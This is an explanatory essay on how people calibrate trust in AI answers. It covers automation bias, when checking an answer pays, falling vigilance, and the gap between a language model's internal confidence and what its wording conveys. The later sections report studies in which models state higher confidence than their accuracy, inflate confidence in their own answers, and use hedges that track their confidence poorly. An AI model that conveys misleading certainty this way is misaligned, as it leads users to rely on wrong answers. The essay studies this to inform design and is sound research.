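# How people calibrate trust in AI guidance, and whether overreliance is a distinct safety concern

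## What does it mean to rely too much on AI guidance?

Overreliance on AI means acting on an AI system's output more than the system's reliability warrants. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where operators sometimes had accidents because they followed an automatic system and sometimes rejected one that would have helped them. Anyone with a phone can now face the same problem when using chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. These chatbots translate, describe pictures, and give advice on health, money or work, and their answers are usually right.

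Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-written answer, the AI Overview, at the top of its results page. If someone looks up ten things and gets one wrong Overview, a realistic error rate, it appears in the same box and the same even tone as the other nine, with links attached like theirs. Oumi, an AI start-up, checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found 85% of the Overviews correct when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% when they ran on Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

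Google warns under every Overview that AI responses may include mistakes. But the warning also appears under the nine good answers, so it can make a reader warier of all ten without identifying the bad one. The links are also a weak guide to accuracy. With Gemini 3, Oumi could not confirm 56% of the correct answers from the pages they linked to. Even if every wrong answer also lacked support, about 85% of the unsupported answers would still be right. Sometimes a reader finds a contradiction by chance, like the user in The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) who noticed that a newspaper article beneath an Overview contradicted it.

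Asking AI for advice is now common, at least among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. These figures don't measure how often people use AI. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, only 20% used it at least once a day.

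### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that work on chatbots still draws on, distinguishes trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

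Circumstances can make people rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Imagine a traveller with a bad rash in a pharmacy where nobody speaks her language. She distrusts her only translation app because she watched it garble a menu the day before. She has no alternative, though, so she relies on it completely, showing the pharmacist her screen and taking what he hands her. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save effort or to find out what it can do.

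So a survey of how much people trust AI is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. A warning may also lower trust without changing behaviour; the traveller, for example, would read the warning and still show the pharmacist her screen.

### Too much and too little

Most experiments on reliance borrow their set-up from older research on advice between people. One participant, the "judge", is given a question and in many versions gives a first answer. The judge then receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and makes the final decision alone. Studies with an AI system as the advisor surged around 2020, and most used systems that predict a single label, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer.

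Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring advice that would have improved the result. People rely on AI appropriately when they avoid both errors, using the system where it is the better guide and their own judgment where it is not. A low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because a person can avoid underreliance entirely by accepting all advice, or overreliance by rejecting all of it.

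Counting every accepted error as overreliance is convenient, but it only roughly captures relying on a tool more than its reliability warrants. Suppose a nurse uses a dose calculator that fails once in a million uses, and one day she accepts a wrong but plausible figure. Few people would say she relied on the calculator too much. Now suppose a man puts his savings into one share because a chatbot recommended it, and the share goes up. His reliance was unwarranted, but a count of accepted errors would miss it. For open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining overreliance as relying on the model and failing to reach the desired outcome. This definition has the same weakness, because whether someone reaches the desired outcome can depend on luck.

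Overreliance is clearest when the user could have caught the error with reasonable effort. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers could have discovered the error by looking up the cases. The nurse had no such easy check, or at least no reason to make one. Studies that count how often people accept errors therefore measure overreliance only indirectly, and the measure is better when participants have the knowledge or the means to catch the mistake.

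The terms for relying on a system too much or too little come from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance, which leads operators to monitor or decide badly, and *disuse* for the neglect of automation. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

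Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal hours. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real one. An operator can reasonably learn to ignore such an alarm, but will then probably ignore the real fault too. The mistake lies with designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Parasuraman and Riley use a separate term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's overreliance may originate in a designer's or manager's decision.

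### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, as when a writer changes a correctly spelled name because the spell-checker underlined it, and errors of omission, as when a writer assumes a page has no mistakes because the spell-checker marked nothing. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error. They may follow a bad recommendation, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that there is no danger.

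People can also rely too little on algorithms, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were especially averse to it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

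Later writers often cited this result as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object that the result is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, and argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Both findings can hold, since someone may rely too much on an algorithm until they first notice an error and too little afterwards.

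Not all users lose trust in language models because of hallucinations, the plausible but false statements these models produce. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These are self-reported attitudes, so they don't show whether anyone's behaviour changed. Some participants had not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost their trust when they saw an example in the questionnaire.

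### Calibration and discrimination

For Lee and See, the right amount of trust matches what the system can do, and they call this match *calibration*. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which tends to produce misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which tends to produce disuse. Research on confidence uses the term in a related sense. A person's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers they feel 90% sure of turn out to be right.

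Calibration alone is not enough, as the ten Overviews show. A reader who feels 90% sure of each one is perfectly calibrated, because nine are right, but she can't tell which one is wrong. She lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever her average confidence. Suppose a second reader feels 60% sure of each right answer and 30% sure of the wrong one. He is poorly calibrated, because he doubts the right answers far too much, but his discrimination is perfect. If he looks up only the answers he feels less than 50% sure of, he catches the error with one check, while the first reader would have to check all ten to be sure of catching it.

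Lee and See use the term *resolution* for a concept close to discrimination, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable automation from less capable automation. They also describe *specificity*, which is high when trust depends on the particular function or moment instead of applying to the system as a whole. For example, a driver with specific trust might follow a navigation app on the motorway but doubt it on a farm track.

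People don't need a suspicious temperament to notice when automation fails. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, in which the automation's reliability was constant. But it fits findings on trust between people, which show that trusting individuals are no more gullible than others and may judge trustworthiness better.

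Users also tend to let what is at stake affect how much they trust an answer. Ryser and colleagues quote a participant who said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but whose trust fell to 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The stakes change how certain a user needs to be before acting, but not the chance that a given answer is right. A user can judge that chance accurately and still misjudge how much certainty the decision requires.

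### What language models change

An autopilot does one job, and its crew can learn what it is for, roughly how it works and how well it has performed. According to Lee and See, trust in automation rests on these three kinds of information. Users know little about how a chatbot produces an answer. They learn how well it performs only when an answer later proves right or wrong, and for much of its advice they never find out.

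Ibrahim and colleagues identify three properties that set language models apart from earlier decision aids. One is that people use them in conversation, so there is often no single moment when the user receives advice and accepts or rejects it. Someone planning a career change might discuss it with a chatbot for an hour. By the end, the chatbot has influenced which options she considers and the words she uses to think about them, though she may not have followed any recommendation. The judge-advisor set-up requires separating the person's contribution from the machine's, which is hard to do in a conversation like this.

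A language model's output can also be partly right. It may state every fact correctly but draw a conclusion that does not follow from them, and a reader may accept its general direction while doubting one figure. It is then hard to say whether the user relied on "the answer". Style can also mislead users. In earlier experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, users tended to trust output with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, and they rated fluent, well-organised text as more trustworthy whether or not it was true. Listeners can partly judge how sure a colleague is from a hesitant tone of voice, but the polish of a language model's prose is a much poorer clue because false statements can be just as polished.

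The same chat window also offers recipes, tax advice, computer code and a reading of a skin complaint. Twenty good recipes are weak evidence that the tax advice is good, yet Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to predict from a model's successes and failures in one field how it will do in another. In Lee and See's terms, the product discourages specific trust. Users can check a translation against the original, but a question such as whether to leave a job has no right answer to check against, so it is unclear even in principle how much reliance would be appropriate.

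### Guidance and companionship

In the Gallup survey, 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, about half the share that had asked it for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues treat emotional dependence as a separate form of overreliance, in which a user becomes inappropriately attached to a model or relies on it for emotional support, possibly in place of other people. The possible harms they list include loneliness, lower self-esteem and loss of autonomy, all of which can occur even if the model says nothing false.

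Reliance on guidance concerns output that can be better or worse as a basis for action, such as a route, a dose, a translated sentence, or a recommendation to accept an offer. Advice about a marriage also counts when somebody acts on it. Emotional dependence is a separate subject that needs different evidence, about wellbeing and relationships over months. The two can occur in the same user, since a person who is fond of a chatbot may follow its advice more readily, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe that link as a question for future research.

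## How accurate must guidance be before a user can follow it unchecked?

The answer depends on what a mistake would cost the user and how cheaply she could catch it. Take a traveller who asks an AI assistant when her train leaves. The assistant gives the right time in 98% of cases. She can spend two minutes comparing its answer with the railway's timetable, which would expose nine wrong times out of ten. (In the tenth case she reads the wrong column.)

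### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the cost of checking and d the chance that a check catches an error. If the traveller never checks, she loses L whenever the answer is wrong, so over many trips her average loss is (1 − p) × L. If she always checks, she pays c every time and loses L only when the answer is wrong and she misses the error, which averages c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper policy whenever

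(1 − p) × d × L > c.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. If she is on her way to the airport, a wrong time might delay her by 500 minutes. The check then saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 500 = 9 minutes on average and takes two, so it is worth making. If a wrong time only means waiting 50 minutes for the next train, the check saves 0.9 minutes, and she is better off skipping it.

Solving for p shows that she can follow the assistant unchecked if its accuracy is above 1 − c/(d × L). This threshold is about 99.6% for the airport trip and 95.6% for the ordinary one. If the assistant is 98% accurate, she can therefore follow its answer to the same question unchecked on the ordinary trip but not on the airport trip.

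The rule assumes that an error takes no further work to fix once it is caught, which is nearly true here because the timetable supplies the right time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models workers who hand tasks to AI and have to redo a task when they catch an error. The work of redoing it must then be subtracted from L, because catching the error saves only the difference.

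Users can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice by assuming that each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. In Lijo's main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the user catches it, and 600 minutes to repair if she doesn't. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or 0.85%. A user who knows the system's true error rate stops at that point whether the system errs in 20% of cases or in 2%. With the better system she finishes sooner but passes on just as many errors. Undetected errors become rarer only when the system errs less than 0.85% of the time and she stops checking altogether. This result is exact only under the assumption about detection, and Lijo finds that it changes under others.

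In this model, a user loses more time by trusting a system too much than by trusting it too little. When a system errs more than 8.5% of the time, a user who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but the errors she lets through leave her with a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A user who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes.

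### Why a more accurate system can let more errors through

In the train example, d stayed at 0.9. If users check less carefully as a system improves, d falls while p rises, so the share of outputs that are both wrong and undetected, (1 − p) × (1 − d), can go up or down.

| Accuracy | Share of errors caught | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Undetected errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 50 | 15 |
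| 98% | 10% | 20 | 18 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

The 98% system makes fewer than half as many errors as the 95% system, but more errors get past the user. The catch rates are only illustrative. If users of the 98% system caught more than a quarter of its errors, fewer would get through than with the 95% system. Above 98.5% accuracy, fewer would get through even if users caught none. So falling vigilance can cancel a moderate gain in accuracy but not a large one, unless people also start to use the system where mistakes do more harm.

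Users can catch a smaller share of errors as guidance becomes more accurate without being careless. Lijo's well-informed user would catch 83% of errors when guidance is 95% accurate but only 58% when it is 98% accurate, because she has fewer errors to find and spends less time looking.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a different model to show that a more precise machine can lead to worse decisions even when its user behaves sensibly. A recruiter sees a machine's prediction about a candidate and can either accept it or make an effort that always yields the right answer. The recruiter is always right if the machine is useless, because they always make the effort, and also if it is perfect, because they don't need to. In between, the prediction is often convincing enough that the effort doesn't seem worth it, and sometimes the prediction is wrong. On balance the recruiter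 is no worse off, because the saved effort makes up for the mistakes, but an employer who suffers the consequences of those mistakes may well be.

### How good is the evidence that vigilance falls?

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, argues that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She adds that operators lose skills they no longer use, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. The paper draws on other people's studies and experience in industry, and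 reports no experiment of its own.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant automation were much worse than the others at noticing when it failed. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

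People were worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability was steady and they had other work to do. This finding is narrower than the claim that people watch a system less the more reliable it is. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) add in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Watching a reliable system less could also be a sensible use of attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task. In its model, the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. The researchers applied the model to existing data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. This is some evidence of real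 complacency, though it comes from a single simulated task.

Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closer to everyday AI advice. In it, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications by the candidates' mathematical ability. Some received recommendations from a system that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and the instructions told them how accurate their system was. Those with the better system spent less time on each application and judged the candidates less accurately. But this comparison rests on 81 recruiters, and the difference in their accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on a plain count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and recruiters who received perfect predictions did best.

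There is fair evidence that busy people miss more failures when they oversee a system whose reliability stays constant, but much weaker evidence that the extra missed failures outweigh a gain in accuracy.

Catch rates may also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study, they missed over half when only 10% of items were targets. These people were not checking an AI's work, but the same effect may apply to users as an AI improves and its errors become rarer. The remaining errors may also be smaller, which could make them harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 55% of the ratings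 that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. If better models stop making large errors first, d will fall even among users who pay as much attention as before.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by the AI company Anthropic of how people use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Experienced users let an agent's actions through automatically more often than newer users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had not simply stopped watching, so counting approvals alone would overstate their complacency.

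### Reversible and irreversible errors

The loss from a wrong answer depends partly on whether the user can still recover from it. Suppose the traveller could still catch her flight by taking a taxi, at a cost equivalent to 20 minutes, if she noticed the wrong train time early enough. If she has a 95% chance of noticing, the average loss from a wrong answer falls from 500 minutes to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 44, and the check is no longer worth making. If her chance is only 50%, the average loss is 260 minutes, and the check takes two minutes but saves 4.7 on average.

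An error is reversible in practice only if somebody notices it in time. Bainbridge describes automatic controllers that hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. She concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but chatbots often don't. Some failures happen too fast for anyone to step in. Bainbridge argues that a plant where this can happen needs a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

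Asking for a user's approval doesn't make an action reversible, because reversibility depends on the action itself and how hard it is to roll back in practice (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions whose consequences are hard to recover from. This puts the checks where L is largest, without prompting users about every file they could easily restore.

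Averages are also a poorer guide when the harm is irreversible. The traveller can miss a few trains and still come out ahead over a year, but someone who takes a fatal dose of a medicine cannot make up the loss later. Designers also have to consider scale, because an error rate of one in 100,000 looks negligible to each user but means ten serious errors in every million uses.

### Errors that cluster

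The rule depends on the chance that a particular answer is right, which can differ greatly from the system's average accuracy. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, 18 of them among the 100 questions about unusual cases. It is 98% accurate overall, but it errs on 18% of the unusual questions and about 0.2% of the rest. With the earlier values of c and d and a loss of 50 minutes, a user who goes by the average would check nothing, although checking an unusual question takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 8.1. With a loss of 500 minutes, the same user would check everything, which would take 2,000 minutes. Checking only the unusual questions would take 200 minutes and still catch about 16 of the 20 errors. Checking the rest would take another 1,800 minutes and catch only about two more, which is not worth the time.

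Users may also encounter a system's weak spots more often than its average suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between two and eight metres long. The long spans represent topics on which the model has little information. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Averaged over the distance walked, the span length is therefore 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens every span but leaves that 80% unchanged. Gans assumes that questions fall evenly along the bridge, so people who mostly ask about common matters may encounter the long spans less often.

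Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need quite different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

The problem is worse still if the user and the system are weak in the same areas. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that when a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, only 8% get past both. This assumes that their errors are independent. If the AI misses every hazard the person misses, 20% get past both, the same as if the person had worked alone.

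### Users who cannot check

As d approaches zero, the benefit of checking does too, and checking stops being worthwhile however large the loss. The answer is no safer, but the user cannot improve on it. For example, a traveller who reads no Japanese cannot judge a Japanese translation, and a blind person cannot see the scene an app describes.

A check can feel useful but have a low d. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a study of 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a fault. Bainbridge described a deeper version of the problem in industry. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the person who must decide which ones to accept has "an impossible task".

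Someone who cannot check the assistant's guidance has to decide whether to use it at all. On the airport trip, a traveller who follows the assistant unchecked loses 10 minutes on average. One who can check loses only three, two for the check and one for the errors she misses. If the assistant saves five minutes compared with the next best way of finding the time, only the traveller who can check should use it. The assistant would have to be right 99.4% of the time to reduce the other traveller's average loss to three minutes. Below that accuracy, that traveller needs help from someone else, such as station staff, or a plan that leaves time to recover.

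### Who should do the calculation?

One objection is that nobody on the way to a train calculates (1 − p) × d × L. Even professionals rely on shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

People do respond to some of the quantities in the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked through suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, as one would expect from the rule. But people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, even though that attitude is little evidence of whether a given suggestion is right.

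The objection shows that the rule describes users poorly, but the rule is still useful to designers and assessors, who have time to do the calculation and can measure its inputs. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses a related calculation to decide when an agent should pause and ask for confirmation during a long task. If each step has at most a 70% chance of being right, the best schedule has a pause after nearly every step, because errors compound. Even at 98% per step, an agent would complete a 20-step task without error only about two-thirds of the time, if errors are independent.

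Designers need a lot of evidence before they tell users that they can skip the check. Lijo points out that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a given threshold requires a number of consecutive error-free audits equal to about three divided by the threshold. For the airport trip, this means about 670 error-free answers, all to the same kind of question.

Designers also need a realistic value for d. Vehicle-safety engineers estimate a similar value, "controllability", which is the driver's chance of averting harm after a fault. A volunteer who tries a product for an hour may catch errors that the same person would miss after six months. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends testing reviewers for habituation by giving them proposals that contain a material error and recording whether they notice. A block stops the action before it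 can do harm.

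## How do users judge how likely an AI answer is to be right?

To decide whether to check an answer, a user needs to estimate how likely that particular answer is to be right. A language model already produces something close to this estimate. It generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a question has four options, the probability the model assigns to the letter C, relative to A, B and D, is a measure of its confidence in C. Chat products usually don't show this number, so the user has to infer from the prose how far to believe the answer.

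Information about how likely an answer is to be right can get lost at three points. The model's internal confidence may not match how often it is right, the words in its answer may not match its internal confidence, and the user may misread those words or judge the answer by something else, such as its length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a model's confidence in its answer is 0.46, while someone who reads its explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

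### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, so that one bin might hold every answer with a confidence between 80% and 90%. For each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

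ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, confₘ is the average confidence of the answers in that bin, and accₘ is the share of them that were right. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each difference, it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

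The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random. With R right answers and W wrong ones, there are R × W such pairs, and

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / (R × W)

An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The table compares three imaginary systems that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

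| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 0 | 0.79 |
| | 40% | 40 | 16 | | |
| C | 100% | 60 | 54 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| | 70% | 40 | 16 | | |

System A marks every answer as 70% likely to be right, and 70% of them are. Like the reader who felt 90% sure of all ten AI Overviews, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. A user with time to check 40 of its 100 answers would find 12 of the 30 errors on average. With system B, she could check the 40 answers marked 40% and find 24 errors. System C is poorly calibrated but would help her find errors equally well, though it would mislead her if she took "100%" at face value when the stakes were high.

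### The gap between model and reader

Steyvers and colleagues used these two measures to compare a model's internal confidence with people's estimates of whether it was right. Their 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer or explanation and estimated the chance that the model was right, without seeing its internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

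Steyvers and colleagues use *calibration gap* for the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and the readers' confidence, and *discrimination gap* for the difference in discrimination. The last column of the table shows the results when the wording of the answers matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
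|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better.

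The evidence that readers trust models too much overall is weaker. The calibration gap for GPT-4o was small, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% accuracy would have been right about the larger sample but would have looked overconfident in the experiment. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because AUC doesn't depend on a reader's overall level of confidence.

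In a further set of experiments, the researchers gave readers a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence followed the phrase closely, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with none (0.57).

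Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching wording to confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" answers when the model's confidence was at most 65% and "sure" answers when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, but no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently tracked its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. GPT-3.5's readers still did better than with ordinary explanations when the researchers averaged over all the cut-offs they tried.

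Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know the right ones, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Recognising a doubtful answer helps users only if they have a more accurate source to consult. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

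### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

All three models in that study are old and much weaker than those of late 2026, so newer models may not show gaps of the same size. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence as a number. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

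This average does not show the strong effect of difficulty, which the researchers isolated with a test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It predicts the person's age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. Models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was under 10%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. For users, this means that stated confidence is most inflated on the questions where errors are most common.

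Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much better calibrated. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models, and their stated confidence correlated far more strongly with the actual probability (0.94 against 0.48). LifeEval may overstate how well calibrated they are on other questions, though, because a model that has learned the life tables can calculate the probability that its guess is close enough, which it can't do for the date of an obscure battle.

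Models also tend to be more confident in an answer because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign higher confidence to an answer, and are less well calibrated, when it appears as their own response than when it appears in the user's message. Flattery alone would have the opposite effect. The result fits a conjecture by Steyvers and colleagues that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates text that supports it. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure may therefore get a more inflated estimate than one who presents the same answer as their own.

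Different measures of a model's confidence don't always agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four of them in 23 small and medium-sized open models and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the share of ten repeated attempts that gave the same answer, then verbal hedges, then stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in most of the other languages.

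This ranking does not always hold. When models answered in free text, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities (an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54), though both were poor. Token probabilities in free text partly reflect how natural the wording is, and a false sentence can sound natural. Michael and colleagues found that the percentages stated by GPT-4o and two Llama models were about as well calibrated as their token probabilities, and often slightly better. However, these models had reasoned in writing before they answered, which distorts the token probabilities. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three measures of internal confidence to the same passages of reasoning and found that they disagreed substantially. There is therefore no single number for a model's internal confidence, and the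 size of the gap between that confidence and readers' confidence depends partly on which measure a researcher picks.

### Do a model's words match its confidence?

A chatbot's hedges could be informative even if it used them differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 80%, regular users could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by regenerating the response several times and counting how many of the new versions did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

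For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so its choice of hedge conveyed little. Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly similar order across question sets. Much of this consistency came from the difference between using a hedge and using none, and it weakened considerably for most models when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without hedges. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

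Large models can do better when the task is only to translate words into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a number, asked for a word or phrase for it, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, missed by 28, which is worse than the 25 expected from a model that always answers 50. The best models therefore don't reliably choose hedges that match their own confidence, even though they have a good grasp of what the words mean.

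### What do readers take the words to mean?

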